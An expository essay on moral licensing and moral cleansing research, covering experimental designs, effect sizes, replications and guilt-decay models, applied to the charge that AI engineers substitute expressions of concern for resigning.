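# Moral licensing, moral cleansing and symbolic gestures that replace costly moral action

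## What moral licensing and moral cleansing mean and how they are tested

Moral licensing is the proposed effect by which a good act makes a person behave less morally afterwards than they would have without it. Moral cleansing is an act after wrongdoing that restores a person's sense of being moral, whether it repairs anything or is only symbolic. Together, the two ideas support a criticism of people who build AI systems they call dangerous. An engineer says that the work could do great harm, feels better for having said it, and carries on. According to this criticism, admitting the danger eases the engineer's conscience, which would otherwise have required resigning or refusing a project.

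### What counts as substitution

A gesture substitutes for an action when the person would have taken the action had they not made the gesture. We can observe the gesture and the missing action, but the charge of substitution depends entirely on whether the engineer would have resigned if she had kept quiet, which we cannot observe.

Three engineers might sign the same public warning about their company's products and all still work there a year later. Ruth believes the warning, but her commitment is weak. She never thought of leaving, and wouldn't have even if there had been nothing to sign. Martin is a hypocrite who believes none of it and signed to look thoughtful. Ines had half written a resignation letter, but signing eased her discomfort and she never sent it. Only Ines's signature replaced a resignation, but a journalist with the list of signatories and the staff directory could not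 tell her apart from the other two. The difference matters because discouraging such gestures would lead Ines to resign, but not Ruth or Martin.

Hypocrisy is the easiest of these to confuse with substitution, because people apply the word to more than pretence. In *Moral cleansing as hypocrisy*, O'Connor, Effron and Lucas (2020) argued that observers also see hypocrisy in someone who feels more virtuous than their conduct merits, even if that person deceives nobody. Their running example is a tobacco executive who secretly gives money to anti-smoking programmes. In one of their experiments, students read about a vice president who spent ten unpaid hours a week on campaigns against addiction. His firm helped either tobacco companies or casinos to sell more. The students rated him more hypocritical when he fought the addiction his firm fed than when he fought the other one (3.64 versus 3.08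 on a seven-point scale).

This is evidence about how onlookers judge. The researchers did not test whether the man would have left the industry if he had not volunteered, and the students could not know. He may deserve to be called a hypocrite even if his volunteering did the addicts some good and replaced no other moral action.

### Licensing and cleansing defined

Licensing, like substitution, is defined by comparison with what a person would otherwise have done. Merritt, Effron and Monin (2010), in *Moral self-licensing*, wrote that past good deeds free people to engage in "behaviors that they would otherwise avoid for fear of feeling or appearing immoral". A woman who usually gives $10 to a street collection but gives $8 after a morning's volunteering has licensed herself if the volunteering caused the $2 drop, even though giving $8 is still a good deed. Merritt and her colleagues left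 open whether good deeds offset bad ones (moral credits) or make them look innocent (moral credentials).

Cleansing covers a wider range of conduct. West and Zhong (2015) divided it into restitution, which corrects the misdeed itself; behavioral cleansing, in which a person makes up for a failing in one area of moral life by doing well in another; and symbolic cleansing, such as washing or ritual, which is connected to the misdeed only symbolically. A driver who dents a parked car can pay for the repair, donate to a hospital instead, or go home and shower. The first two are moral compensation, the form of cleansing that consists of real good deeds or amends, while the shower benefits only the driver. A display of concern about one's own work is close to symbolic cleansing, at least until somebody acts on the warning.

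### The two-step experiment

Psychologists compare groups of people because they can't observe the same person both doing and not doing a moral act. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann et al., 2024) describes the design that nearly all of this research shares. In the first step, some participants do something moral, such as signing a petition, recall a time they helped someone, or imagine volunteering. A control group does something morally neutral, thinks about another person's conduct, or does nothing. In the second step, everyone faces the same choice, such as how much to give to charity or whether to cheat on a task that pays by results. The difference between the two groups' averages is the estimated effect of the first act.

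Researchers have to assign participants to groups at random. If they compared people who had chosen to sign a petition with people who had not, they would probably find the signers more generous, simply because generous people are more likely to sign petitions. Random assignment spreads generosity, income and mood about evenly across both groups, so the first act is the only systematic difference between them.

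Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin published one much-cited test in 2009. Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues repeated it in the Netherlands with the original questionnaire, in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* (2014). Students believed they were in a study of handwriting. Each student received nine words, which were either flattering traits, unflattering traits or neutral terms. They copied each word four times, then wrote a short story about themselves using all nine. After some filler questions, they learned that the laboratory was inviting participants to pledge a small sum to a good cause. The researchers used the size of the pledge as the outcome.

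A first act can be good or bad, and later behavior can be better or worse than the control group's, so there are four possible patterns.

| Pattern | First act | Later conduct, against control | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral licensing | Good | Worse | After a day's volunteering, a man leaves some income off his tax return |
| Positive consistency | Good | Better | A student helps to advertise a blood drive and then signs up to give blood |
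| Moral compensation | Bad | Better | A manager snaps at a junior colleague and then stays late to help her |
| Negative consistency | Bad | Worse | An employee pads one expense claim and pads the next one further |

"Worse" can mean more of something bad or less of something good, so extra cheating and smaller donations both count as licensing.

Two features of the design limit how far its results apply to the charge. Ferguson and her co-authors included only studies that measured the second choice in the same session as the first act, since people would do other good and bad things over a longer gap. That is sound method, but the evidence therefore covers only what people do in one sitting, while the engineer's choice stays open for years. The experiment also has only two steps, while the charge has three, in which the engineer does something harmful, then expresses concern, then faces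 a costly choice. A direct test would make people feel guilty, let a random half of them express it, and then offer everyone a costly way to make amends.

### Why the control group has to be neutral

Some researchers left out the neutral control group and compared people who recalled a good deed with people who recalled a bad one. Suppose the first group gives $3 on average and the second gives $5. Whether this shows licensing depends on how much people give after recalling something morally neutral. If they give $5, the good memory lowered giving, which is licensing. If they give $3, the good memory had no effect and the bad one raised giving, which is compensation. If they give $4, both effects are present. If they give $2, the good memory raised giving, which is the opposite of licensing, and the bad memory raised it more.

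The third study in *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, which recruited 940 Americans online, is an example of this. People who had written about their bad traits pledged more than people who had written about their good ones (p = .044). The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the first act made no difference, and researchers conventionally call a gap statistically significant when p is below .05. With only those two groups, a researcher could have reported licensing. But people who wrote about their good traits did not differ detectably from the neutral group (p = .729), whereas those who wrote about their bad traits pledged more than the neutral group did (p = .020), so the gap was compensation. The finding was also fragile, since the same writing task had no effect on a second measure of cooperation in that study, and the two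 earlier Dutch studies had found no differences.

Mullen and Monin (2016), in *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior*, found so many experiments without a baseline that they named them "donut" designs. Ferguson and her co-authors excluded comparisons of good with bad that had no control group. It is less clear how much the missing baselines distorted the overall picture. When Blanken, van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2015) pooled 91 comparisons in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Moral Licensing*, the average effect was almost the same with a neutral control as with a negative one. However, this result compares different experiments, so it does not show which effect a particular donut study found.

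### Effect size and the number of people needed

A gap of 60 cents in donations is large if nearly everyone gives about the same and trivial if gifts range from nothing to $100. Researchers therefore divide the gap by the standard deviation, a measure of how much people within a group differ. The result is the effect size, written d, or g when corrected for small samples. If gifts have a standard deviation of $2, an effect of d = 0.31 is a gap of 62 cents. If one person is drawn at random from each group, the person from the licensed group behaves worse half the time when there is no effect, about 59% of the time at d = 0.31, and about 73% of the time at d = 0.87.

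Statistical power is the chance that a study will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Researchers usually aim for 80%, and a short calculation gives the number of people this takes. With n people in each group, the measured effect size scatters around the true one with a typical error of about √(2/n). To be significant at the 5% level, in a test that allows for a gap in either direction, the measured effect must lie at least 1.96 of these errors from zero. For it to clear that bar 80% of the time, the true effect must lie a further 0.84 errors out, at 2.80 in all. So d = 2.80 × √(2/n), and solving for n gives

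n per group = 2 × 2.80² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d².

The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of d, so an effect half as large takes four times as many people to detect. Three values of d from the licensing literature show how quickly the required sample grows as the effect shrinks.

| Effect size d | Where the value comes from | Gap in gifts (standard deviation $2) | People per group |
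|---|---|---|---|
| 0.87 | Men in Monin and Miller's first experiment, 2001 | $1.74 | 21 |
| 0.31 | Average of 91 comparisons, Blanken and colleagues | $0.62 | 164 |
| 0.15 | Repeat of the 2001 experiment at many sites | $0.30 | 698 |

The top row makes the original result look stronger than it was. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Licensing via Credentials* that the women in that experiment showed an effect of only 0.10.

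Few studies were this large. Sachdeva and her co-authors had 14 to 17 people in each group, which gives roughly a one in seven chance of detecting an effect of 0.31. Blanken and her co-authors estimated that the studies they pooled had an average power of 28%. In *Moral Licensing*, Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024) repeated a random sample of published studies. They calculated that the median original study had a 58.6% chance of detecting even the effect it reported, and an 11.1% chance of detecting the effect they found when they repeated it.

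### Publication bias and two remedies

A significant result from a very small study almost certainly exaggerates the effect. With 20 people per group, a measured effect has to reach about d = 0.64 to count as significant. If the true effect is 0.15, every study of that size that finds licensing will report it at more than four times its real strength. Studies with more accurate estimates will be non-significant, and authors and journals have tended not to publish those. Averaging the published studies does not remove this publication bias, because the average leaves out the unpublished ones.

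Researchers look for publication bias in two main ways. They track down unpublished studies and compare them with published ones. Blanken and her co-authors found an average effect of 0.43 in published studies and 0.11 in unpublished ones. Researchers also plot each study's effect against its precision. If every study were published, the small ones would scatter evenly on both sides of the true value and the large ones would cluster near it, forming a funnel. When small studies with weak or negative results are missing, one lower corner of the funnel is empty. This gap suggests publication bias but doesn't prove it, because small studies can differ from large ones for other reasons.

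A direct replication repeats a study with the same method on new participants, and it avoids the exaggeration by using a larger sample. It never matches the original exactly. The Dutch students differed from the American ones, and the online version asked people to pledge part of a bonus they might win, whereas the original asked for their own money. Replication alone also doesn't eliminate publication bias, because failed replications can go unpublished too.

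Registered reports help prevent studies from going unpublished because of their results. Reviewers judge the question and method before any data exist, and if they approve, they commit to accepting the finished paper whatever the results. Xiao and colleagues used this format to repeat Monin and Miller's second experiment. Chambers (2023), in *Revisiting moral licensing*, recommended their plan in June 2023, sixteen months after they submitted it. They collected data only after that recommendation, as Chambers (2024) confirmed in *No reliable evidence of a 'moral credential' effect*, which recommended the completed report in April 2024. After exclusions by rules fixed in advance, 932 people remained. The licensing effect was between 0.02 and 0.08 when the later choice concerned race, but ran in the opposite direction, between −0.50 and −0.38, when it concerned gender.

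The sample-size rule also applies to this study. Its 932 participants were split into six groups of about 155, enough to reliably detect an effect of about 0.32 in either scenario. The study could easily have missed an effect of 0.15.

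## How a past good deed might excuse a later bad one

Psychologists have two main explanations of how a good deed could lead to a bad one, and both depend on how people see themselves. In the moral credits explanation, people know the later act is wrong but feel their good deed entitles them to do it. In the moral credentials explanation, the good deed keeps them from seeing the later act as wrong. An AI engineer who speaks out but stays in her job might think that speaking out has earned her the right to stay, or that someone who speaks out can't be doing much harm.

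### Moral credits

Nisan proposed the credits account in 1990. As Ferguson and colleagues describe it, good deeds raise a person's moral self-image, which is how moral they believe they are, and bad deeds lower it. Each person has an equilibrium point at which they feel comfortably moral. When a good deed lifts their self-image above that point, they can do something wrong and still feel like a decent person. Merritt and colleagues compare this to a bank account, in which good deeds are deposits and bad deeds are withdrawals.

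To illustrate this account with invented numbers, suppose Hannah's moral self-image is scored from 0 to 100 and she starts the day at her equilibrium point of 60. A morning at a food bank raises her score to 68. In the afternoon a cashier gives her too much change, and keeping it would lower her score by 5 points. On an ordinary day that would leave her at 55, below her equilibrium, so she would hand the money back. Today it leaves her at 63, so she keeps it. An hour later another cashier makes the same mistake. Keeping the money this time would take her down to 58, so she returns it. On this account, later bad deeds use up the licence that a good deed provides.

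Hannah's starting level matters as much as the deed. Suppose she had begun the day at 50 because she had been cruel to her sister. The food bank would have lifted her only to 58, still below the 60 at which she feels comfortable, so she would have returned the change both times. But she would then have needed only 2 more points instead of 10, giving her less reason to ring her sister and apologise. A good deed can therefore displace another even in someone who never builds up a surplus. This version comes closest to the charge against AI staff, in which harmful work pushes the engineer below her equilibrium and talking about the danger brings her most of the way back.

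One difficulty for the charge is that, as Merritt and colleagues state the account, good deeds offset bad deeds of similar size. Signing an open letter takes almost no effort, so it should excuse only a small lapse. It could hardly excuse years of work that the signer thinks might be catastrophic. Someone pressing the charge could answer that people overvalue their own gestures. That may well be true, but the account has no rule for weighing deeds, so a researcher can fit it to nearly any result by deciding afterwards how much the first deed counted.

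Some evidence supports the step from good deed to self-image. Merritt and colleagues describe experiments by Khan and Dhar, published in 2006, in which some people imagined doing something altruistic, such as volunteering for a charity. They were then more likely to choose a luxury, such as designer jeans, over something useful, such as a vacuum cleaner. They also rated themselves as more compassionate and helpful, and this rise in self-ratings statistically accounted for the change in their choices. The credits account predicts this pattern, but the statistical link can't prove that the self-ratings caused the choices, and choosing a luxury is a very mild form of wrongdoing.

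### Moral credentials

Monin and Miller (2001), in *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice*, started from a different problem, that many acts have both an innocent and a shameful explanation. A manager who wants to send a man to sell cement on building sites might be thinking about how the foremen would treat a woman, or he might be sexist, and he may not be sure which. If he fears that he is being sexist, he will avoid choosing the man even when his reason is innocent. A record of treating women fairly removes this fear because people believe they are consistent. A man who has shown that he isn't sexist can assume that this decision isn't sexist either.

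On this account, the good deed only removes what was holding a person back from something they already wanted to do. The manager wanted to send a man all along, and the credential made him feel free to do it. Monin and Miller thought this could be good or bad, because credentials let well-meaning people say what they think without fear of being misread, but also let bigots act on their prejudice.

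A moral credential can rest on weak evidence of virtue. In two of Monin and Miller's experiments, people earned one by choosing the best-qualified candidate for a job, who was a woman or a Black man. A committed sexist might have chosen the same woman out of self-interest. Yet participants behaved as though they had clearly shown they were fair, which Monin and Miller compared to treating a little goodwill as great virtue.

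Credentials fit the idea that token support replaces costly action better than credits do, because the gesture doesn't have to match the later act in size. The later act does have to allow an innocent interpretation, as work on a dangerous technology often does. An engineer can tell herself that her company is more careful than its rivals, and having publicly expressed worry about the risks would make that easier to believe.

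People may even collect moral credentials before they need them. In a 2009 study that Merritt and colleagues describe, participants looked at a White and a Black job applicant, knowing they would choose between them a day later. Meanwhile, they judged whether five ambiguous incidents were racist. In one, a police officer stopped a Black man whose clothes and hair matched a suspect's. Participants called more of the incidents racist when the White applicant was better qualified. Merritt and colleagues took this as preparation for a choice that might look bad.

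### Where the predictions differ

Both accounts can be true, and Merritt and colleagues expected them to apply in different situations. One factor should be whether the good and bad acts belong to the same domain, or part of moral life. A record of hiring women helps explain a later decision about a female applicant, but it has no bearing on $20 missing from the till. Credentials should therefore work only within a domain, whereas credits should also work across domains. Ambiguity should matter too, because a credential can't make a blatant wrong look innocent, while a person with enough credits could commit one knowingly.

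Later writers added an exception to the credits account. A man who campaigns against sexism and then does something blatantly sexist looks like a hypocrite, and the fear of looking like one should stop him, however many credits he has. The table shows what each account predicts for a manager who has just hired a well-qualified woman.

| Later act | Example | Moral credits | Moral credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
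| Same domain, ambiguous | He prefers a man for a job on building sites | Licensing | Licensing |
| Same domain, blatant | He refuses to promote a woman because "women can't lead" | No licensing, for fear of hypocrisy | No licensing |
| Different domain, ambiguous | He claims a dinner with an old friend as a business expense | Licensing | No licensing |
| Different domain, blatant | He takes cash from the till | Licensing | No licensing |

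Monin and Miller expected that an earlier good act would not license a blatant wrong in the same domain. They thought it might instead lead people to stay consistent with it and behave better than if they had never done it.

Licensing in the top row fits both accounts, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. Licensing in the bottom two rows would point to credits. Evidence for credentials over credits would require finding no licensing in those two rows, and a small experiment that finds no effect proves very little. Merritt and colleagues proposed two more direct tests. Researchers could ask people how bad the later act is. Someone using credits should think it as bad as anyone else does, while someone with credentials should think it less bad. Or researchers could offer several temptations in a row, as in Hannah's case, since only credits run out.

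Effron and Monin came closest to such a test in a study of onlookers. They told participants about an executive who had promoted five White employees and passed over two Black ones. He said that only competence had mattered in the ambiguous version, and suggested that African Americans make poor managers in the blatant one. Participants who knew of an executive's earlier good deeds condemned his later conduct less, unless it was blatantly wrong and in the same domain as the good deeds, in which case he seemed hypocritical to them. When the conduct was ambiguous and in the same domain, the good deeds changed how participants interpreted it. When the conduct was in another domain, participants excused it while accepting that it was wrong.

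So people use both kinds of reasoning, at least about others. It is unclear whether they reason the same way about themselves. Ferguson and colleagues note that there was no direct evidence that fear of hypocrisy restrains people's own conduct in this pattern.

### Rejecting prejudice before a hiring choice

In their first experiment, Monin and Miller asked 202 students on the Princeton campus to fill in a short anonymous survey. One group judged whether five sexist statements about "most women" were right or wrong, such as "most women are not really smart". Another group judged the same statements about "some women", which are harder to reject. The remaining students saw no statements. Everyone then imagined running a small cement company that needed someone to visit building sites and bargain with foremen. They rated whether the job suited one sex better on a seven-point scale, where 4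 meant no difference and higher numbers favored men.

Students rejected an average of 4.15 of the five statements when the wording was "most", and 2.49 when it was "some". Men who had judged the "most" statements then leaned further towards a man for the job (5.1 on average) than men who had judged the "some" statements (4.4) or seen none (4.6). Among women the three averages were 4.4, 4.3 and 4.4. Monin and Miller hadn't predicted this difference between the sexes. They suggested that the statements had insulted the women instead of reassuring them, and some women had complained about the items. The wording made no difference for another 39 men who read the statements and rated only how ambiguous they were, so reading sexist claims was not enough to produce the effect.

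The effect size of 0.87 that later writers quote for this experiment compares men in the "most" group with men in the "some" group. It is a poor measure of licensing, because students in the "some" group had not rejected about half of the sexist statements and may have felt they had something to make up for. The effect was 0.61 when men in the "most" group were compared with the neutral group, men who saw no statements.

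In the second experiment, which used the hiring task, Monin and Miller asked 132 students to choose one of five applicants to a consulting firm. Four were always White men. The fifth clearly had the best record and was a White woman, a Black man or, in the control group, another White man. Students then answered either the cement question or a similar one about a police force whose officers had driven out a Black colleague. Those whose top applicant was a woman or a Black man leaned further towards a man or a White person for the second job, averaging 4.8 against 4.4 in the control group. This time women showed the effect as well.

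Monin and Miller repeated the race version with 191 students and found the effect again (p < .0005). It was about as strong in students who cared a lot about avoiding prejudice as in those who cared little. In their third experiment, with only 30 participants, they found a similar effect when a different experimenter, who seemed unaware of the first choice, collected the second answer. This suggested that people were reassuring themselves as well as their audience.

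Monin and Miller also considered whether students favored a man simply to balance having just favored a woman. They rejected this because students in the control group had chosen a man and did not go on to favor a woman. That reply is weak because every applicant in the control group was a White man, so those students had passed over no women and had nothing to balance.

The licensed act was also small. Even the students with credentials ended up less than one point from "no difference" on a question about an imaginary job, and the scenario had given them a respectable reason to prefer a man.

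Ebersole, Atherton and colleagues (2016), in *Many Labs 3*, repeated the survey experiment at 20 universities in the United States and Canada and with an online sample. Among 3,134 participants, those who had judged the "most" statements favored a man slightly more than those who had judged the "some" statements (4.44 against 4.31). The effect size was 0.15, and a difference this large would rarely arise by chance in so big a sample (p < .001). Only three of the 21 samples showed a significant effect in the predicted direction on their own. So few would be expected even if the effect were real, because a sample of about 135, the average for the universities, has roughly a 14% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15.

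Comparing 0.87 with 0.15 exaggerates the decline somewhat, because the first figure is for men only and the second is for everyone. The original effect for men and women combined, weighted by their numbers, was about 0.46, and it shrank to about a third of that. The decline was steeper for men alone, because Ebersole and colleagues found no difference between the sexes.

There is also reason to be careful with the 0.15 itself. Ebersole and colleagues had planned to test whether the effect differed between men and women, and it didn't (p = .985). They added the test of the overall effect after seeing the combined results, because they wanted more working effects for their main question, whether findings change over a semester. But Monin and Miller had predicted the overall effect from the start, so the late addition is a minor flaw.

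A bigger limitation is that Ebersole and colleagues used a donut design, which leaves out the neutral group of students who saw no statements. Part of the gap could therefore be compensation by people in the "some" group. This is plausible because the neutral group's average fell between the other two in the original experiment. Ebersole and colleagues also asked participants whether women are as able as men to do any kind of job. Whether participants had earlier answered the "most" or the "some" statements made no detectable difference to their replies. The credentials account predicts this result because a sexist reply would be blatant, but so does the view that licensing hardly exists.

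Xiao and colleagues repeated the hiring experiment, not the survey, so their failure to find a consistent effect does not contradict the small effect in *Many Labs 3*. Their reversed result for gender came from the cement question, where people who had been able to choose a female star applicant were less inclined to favor a man afterwards. They also had some people who had seen a Black star applicant answer the question about gender, and some who had seen a female star applicant answer the question about race. They found no evidence that credentials from the other domain worked less well. This would have counted against the credentials account if the experiment had shown a strong licensing effect, but there was no reliable effect for the change of domain to weaken.

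### Writing about one's own virtues

Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin's 2009 experiments became a standard example of moral credits because they seemed to show both licensing and cleansing. People who wrote about themselves using flattering words gave little to charity, while those who used unflattering words gave a lot. In one version, some participants wrote about somebody else instead, and the choice of words made no difference to their giving. This suggested that the effect came from self-image rather than exposure to words like "kind" or "selfish". In another version, participants imagined managing a factory whose competitors had all agreed to run costly pollution filters 60% of the time, and said how often they would run their own.

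The original evidence for licensing in these experiments was weak. Comparing the flattering words with neutral ones gives an effect of 0.62 for donations and 0.59 for the filters. But the groups were so small that both 95% confidence intervals, the ranges of true effects reasonably compatible with the data, included zero (−0.11 to 1.35 for donations and −0.12 to 1.30 for the filters). The significant results came from comparing all three groups at once, and the people who had written about their faults contributed to that difference.

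*Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect* reports two Dutch studies and an online study of 940 Americans. The Dutch studies repeated the donation experiment with 105 students and the filter experiment with 150, and the online study used both outcomes. None of the three found licensing, but they differ in how much they can rule out. By the rule for sample sizes given earlier, the first Dutch study had about a 74% chance of detecting an effect of 0.62 between the flattering and neutral groups, and the second had about an 83% chance of detecting 0.59. Their chances of detecting the pooled average of 0.31 were only about 26% and 33%. Only the online study counts against an effect of that size, because it had a 97% chance of detecting one. Its chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 was slightly less than 50%.

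Blanken and her co-authors then pooled their three results with the two original ones and found an average licensing effect of 0.07, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.35. This writing task probably produces little or no licensing, although the interval includes a modest effect.

The same kind of task has also produced the opposite result. Ferguson and colleagues point to a 2009 experiment by Aquino and co-workers in which people who wrote about having moral traits behaved more generously than people who wrote about neutral ones. The credits account doesn't explain why one group of students would treat a flattering story about themselves as credit against later bad behavior, while another would treat it as a standard to live up to.

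### Green shopping and cheating

Mazar and Zhong's 2010 experiment is the most important of the three for the credits account, because its two acts are unrelated. As Merritt and colleagues describe it, participants chose products from a selection that was either mostly environmentally friendly, such as energy-efficient light bulbs, or mostly conventional. They then did a task in which wrong answers could earn them money, and they paid themselves from the experimenter's cash. People who had shopped from the green selection gave more wrong answers on purpose and took more money than they had won. Looking at the green products without choosing any did not have the same effect.

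Credentials can't explain the result, because buying a light bulb is no evidence that a person is honest about money, and taking unearned cash is hard to see as innocent. If the result is sound, people carry moral credit from one part of life to another and use it to excuse acts they know are wrong.

Ferguson and colleagues report that Urban and co-workers failed to replicate the finding in 2019. This weakens the theory more than a failed replication of the hiring task would, because the hiring task fits both accounts and so couldn't favor either. The failed replication doesn't rule out credits entirely. Ferguson and colleagues pooled the wider literature and found licensing in studies that measured bad conduct such as cheating, but they also concluded that neither account readily explained the overall pattern.

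### Defences of the original findings

One defence is that the materials no longer mean the same thing to participants. Reviewing the completed replication for Chambers, Štěpán Bahník suggested that students around 2000 may have felt they were choosing the star applicant despite her sex or his race, while participants today may feel they are choosing that applicant because of it. They would then no longer see their choice as evidence that they aren't prejudiced. As a possible sign of this, Bahník noted that participants in the new study chose the female or Black star more often than the White male one, whereas Monin and Miller had found no significant difference.

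This is a reasonable explanation of one failure, but nobody can check it properly because nobody asked the Princeton students how virtuous their choice had felt. If a good deed gives credentials only in certain decades and places, researchers need to measure whether it does so before they predict licensing from it, and they can't infer from a 2001 experiment what a signature does for an AI engineer now. The defence also doesn't apply as easily to the writing task, because only about five years separated the original from its repeats. A pilot test did find that the flattering words sounded slightly more positive to Americans than to the Dutch, but both groups rated them as very positive, and the online study used Americans.

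Another defence is that people in online samples may hurry through tasks for small payments. This can apply to Xiao and colleagues and to the largest of the three Dutch attempts, which was online. But the other two took place in a laboratory and found no licensing either. The online attempt also screened out 160 people who failed to follow simple instructions, and it was the only one of the three to find compensation. Careless answers should pull an effect towards zero, so they can't easily explain why the gender result in the hiring experiment reversed.

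*Many Labs 3* tested whether participants were reading instructions, and 37.3% of the university students failed. The credentials effect was not reliably stronger among participants who passed. Ebersole and colleagues also randomized the order of the tasks, and the effect did not detectably depend on whether the survey came early or late in the session.

Blanken and her co-authors raised the most serious doubt about their own replications, which is that many participants hadn't done the writing task properly. In the three studies, between 44% and 56% wrote about someone else or turned the words around, for instance by saying they were not especially caring. A person who has just denied being kind has not gained any moral credit. When the researchers kept only the students who had written about their own good traits, the flattering and neutral groups still did not differ, but this left only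 28 such students in the first study and 42 in the second. Dropping people for what they wrote also undoes some of the benefit of random assignment, since people who are willing to praise themselves may differ from the rest.

The defence is weaker because the instructions in Sachdeva and her co-authors' first experiment did not explicitly tell students to use the nine words in a story about themselves. Blanken and her co-authors took their clearer wording from a later experiment in the same series.

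## How guilt prompts amends and how the prompt fades

When Blanken and her co-authors repeated the writing task online, people pledged more to charity after describing their own faults than after writing something neutral. Guilt is a likely reason, because it is unpleasant and doing good seems to relieve it. A guilty person therefore has a motive to help that other people lack. The charge that AI staff replace amends with talk depends on this motive, since talk can replace amends only if guilt would otherwise have prompted them.

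### The broken camera

In a 1972 study, Regan, Williams and Sparling looked for this motive in a shopping center. According to *Catholic guilt?* (McKay, Herold and Whitehouse, 2012), a man asked women to take his photograph, and the camera failed. Some of the women believed they had broken it, while others heard that the malfunction was not their fault. Another shopper then passed by and dropped something, and the women who thought they had broken the camera were more likely to help.

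The women helped the shopper after harming the man with the camera. Their help did nothing for him, so they weren't compensating him for the damage or trying to win back his good opinion. McKay and colleagues use the word "presumably" to acknowledge that they are inferring the women's guilt from the set-up. The women may instead have been flustered, or keen to show that they weren't careless people.

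*Emotion and prosocial behavior* (2017) describes similar experiments from the 1960s and 1970s, in which participants believed they had given someone an electric shock, knocked over a table of thesis data or injured a baby laboratory rat. These experiments are useful because they tested the same idea with different accidents, but they are not direct replications of the camera study. In that study, helping with a stranger's dropped shopping took only a few seconds, so we can't infer that a woman who stopped to help would also have paid for a new camera.

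Guilt may also affect which good deed a person chooses. Park and Meyvis found in *Moral Accounting* that people spent money more generously on others when they associated it with guilt over a moral violation. When the guilt came from a lapse of self-control, they spent more on improving themselves. An engineer who feels guilty about endangering strangers should therefore be drawn more towards helping other people than towards improving herself, for example by joining a gym.

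### Guilt that decays

Gneezy, Imas and Madarász's theory of conscience accounting also considers how moral behavior changes over time. Gneezy and Imas presented an early version as a talk, *Conscience Accounting* (2011), in which they proposed that people who have lied give to charity to balance the lie and protect their self-image. This is close to the moral credits account. In *Conscience accounting* (2012), Madarász, Gneezy and Imas built a model around guilt instead. In this model, people feel guilty when they break a norm they accept. The guilt fades over time, and their willingness to do good rises and falls with it.

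The change matters because the two versions lead to different predictions about delay. If Hannah's moral self-image has dropped from 60 to 50, the credits account gives no reason for it to recover while she waits. Guilt fades by itself, so if guilt is the cause, someone who lied this morning and has done nothing since should be less willing to make amends tonight than right after the lie.

A simplified version of the idea shows how this works. Let G be the guilt a person feels just after a violation, measured by what she would pay to be rid of it. Suppose a fraction δ of it survives each hour, so that after t hours she has Gδᵗ left. If a donation costing x removes a fraction r of the guilt she still feels, she donates when

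r × G × δᵗ > x.

Suppose Leila has lied to a stranger for money and would pay $12 to stop feeling bad about it. Her guilt halves every hour, and a $4 donation would remove half of whatever remains. If a collector comes by at once, she gives, because the donation buys her $6 of relief. If he comes an hour later, she keeps her money, because her guilt is down to $6 and the donation would buy only $3 of relief. She stops being willing to give after about 35 minutes. Leila has learned nothing new and her values are the same, yet by the evening she would refuse to sign a pledge she would gladly have signed in the first half hour. Economists call this kind of reversal dynamic inconsistency.

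Gneezy, Imas and Madarász (2014) tested the model in two experiments, reported in *Conscience Accounting*. Participants first faced a temptation to act unethically and then decided whether to donate to charity. In *Dishonesty and Charitable Behavior*, Cojoc and Stoian (2012) describe the temptation as a chance to deceive other participants for personal gain, and say the experimenter could see who had lied. Participants who made the immoral choice were more likely to donate than those who did not. Donation rates were also higher when the opportunity came soon after the unethical choice than when it came later.

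The comparison of liars with honest people is weaker evidence than the camera study because participants chose whether to lie, so the two groups probably differed beforehand. If liars tend to be less generous, the true effect of lying on giving is larger than the observed gap. But successful liars also have more money to give away, which could produce the same gap without any guilt. The extra money is a less likely explanation for the effect of delay, since the amount stays the same during the wait.

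*Breaking Bad* (Seidel, 2025), a later preregistered experiment, found no sign that liars give more to charity. Seidel paired people so that one, the sender, knew what each option paid and could mislead the other for money. Three quarters of the senders lied. Each sender then made a joint donation to a local charity, either with the person they had just advised or with a newcomer who knew nothing about the advice. The liars gave no more than the honest senders in either condition, although lying paid better.

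Seidel's joint donation may have hidden some guilt, because a liar who gave generously beside the person she had cheated might have revealed how much she had earned. Liars did give more when their partner was a newcomer, which removed most of that risk, but they still did not give more than honest senders. Lying was also so common in this experiment that many senders may not have thought it wrong. Seidel was testing a related theory about "laundering" dishonest money and did not repeat the earlier procedure, so her result limits how widely conscience accounting applies but does not show that the original findings were false.

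Guilt does not always fade quickly, either. McKay and colleagues cite a 2003 study by Ketelaar and Au in which people played a bargaining game selfishly. Those who felt guilty about it cooperated more in a later round than those who did not, even when that round came a week later. People prone to guilt may be more cooperative anyway, so the guilt itself may not have caused the difference. Playing the same game again may also have brought the guilt back.

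An engineer goes back to the same work every day, so her guilt may never have time to fade. Suppose each day's work adds $4 of guilt and half of the total disappears overnight. She ends the first day with $4, the second with $6 and the third with $7, and the total keeps rising towards $8 but never passes it. She could feel mildly guilty for years without ever feeling guilty enough to make an expensive remedy worthwhile. Resigning would be worth more to her than a single donation, because it would also stop the daily additions, but it would cost far more. If her guilt never grew strong enough to make her resign, she, like Ruth, would have stayed even if there had been nothing to sign.

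### Amends planned in advance

In the cases so far, people thought of amends only after doing wrong. But a person who knows beforehand that she will be able to make amends can take that into account when deciding whether to do wrong.

Suppose Omar could cheat for an extra $15, but the guilt would bother him as much as losing $20, so he stays honest. Now suppose he knows that he could give $8 to charity afterwards and that this would remove three quarters of the guilt. The remaining guilt would bother him as much as losing $5. Together with the donation, that is like losing $13, which is less than the $15 he would gain, so the chance to donate leads him to cheat. The charity gets $8 only because Omar has taken $15 from someone else.

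Both teams of economists tested this. In *Conscience Accounting*, people who knew they could donate afterward behaved more unethically than people who did not know. Cojoc and Stoian found the same tendency in a different task, with 130 students at Stanford and at California State University, East Bay. Each student rolled three dice in private, up to 80 times, and reported the results on a computer. Nobody checked the dice. Reporting three fives ended the task and gave the student a chance of winning $25 instead of $10. That chance was 90% after the first roll and fell with every further roll. All the students read about the American Red Cross at the start, but only about half learned then that they could later give it some of their winnings.

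| | Did not know about the donation | Knew about the donation |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 64 | 66 |
| Reported three fives within 10 rolls | 9% | 18% |
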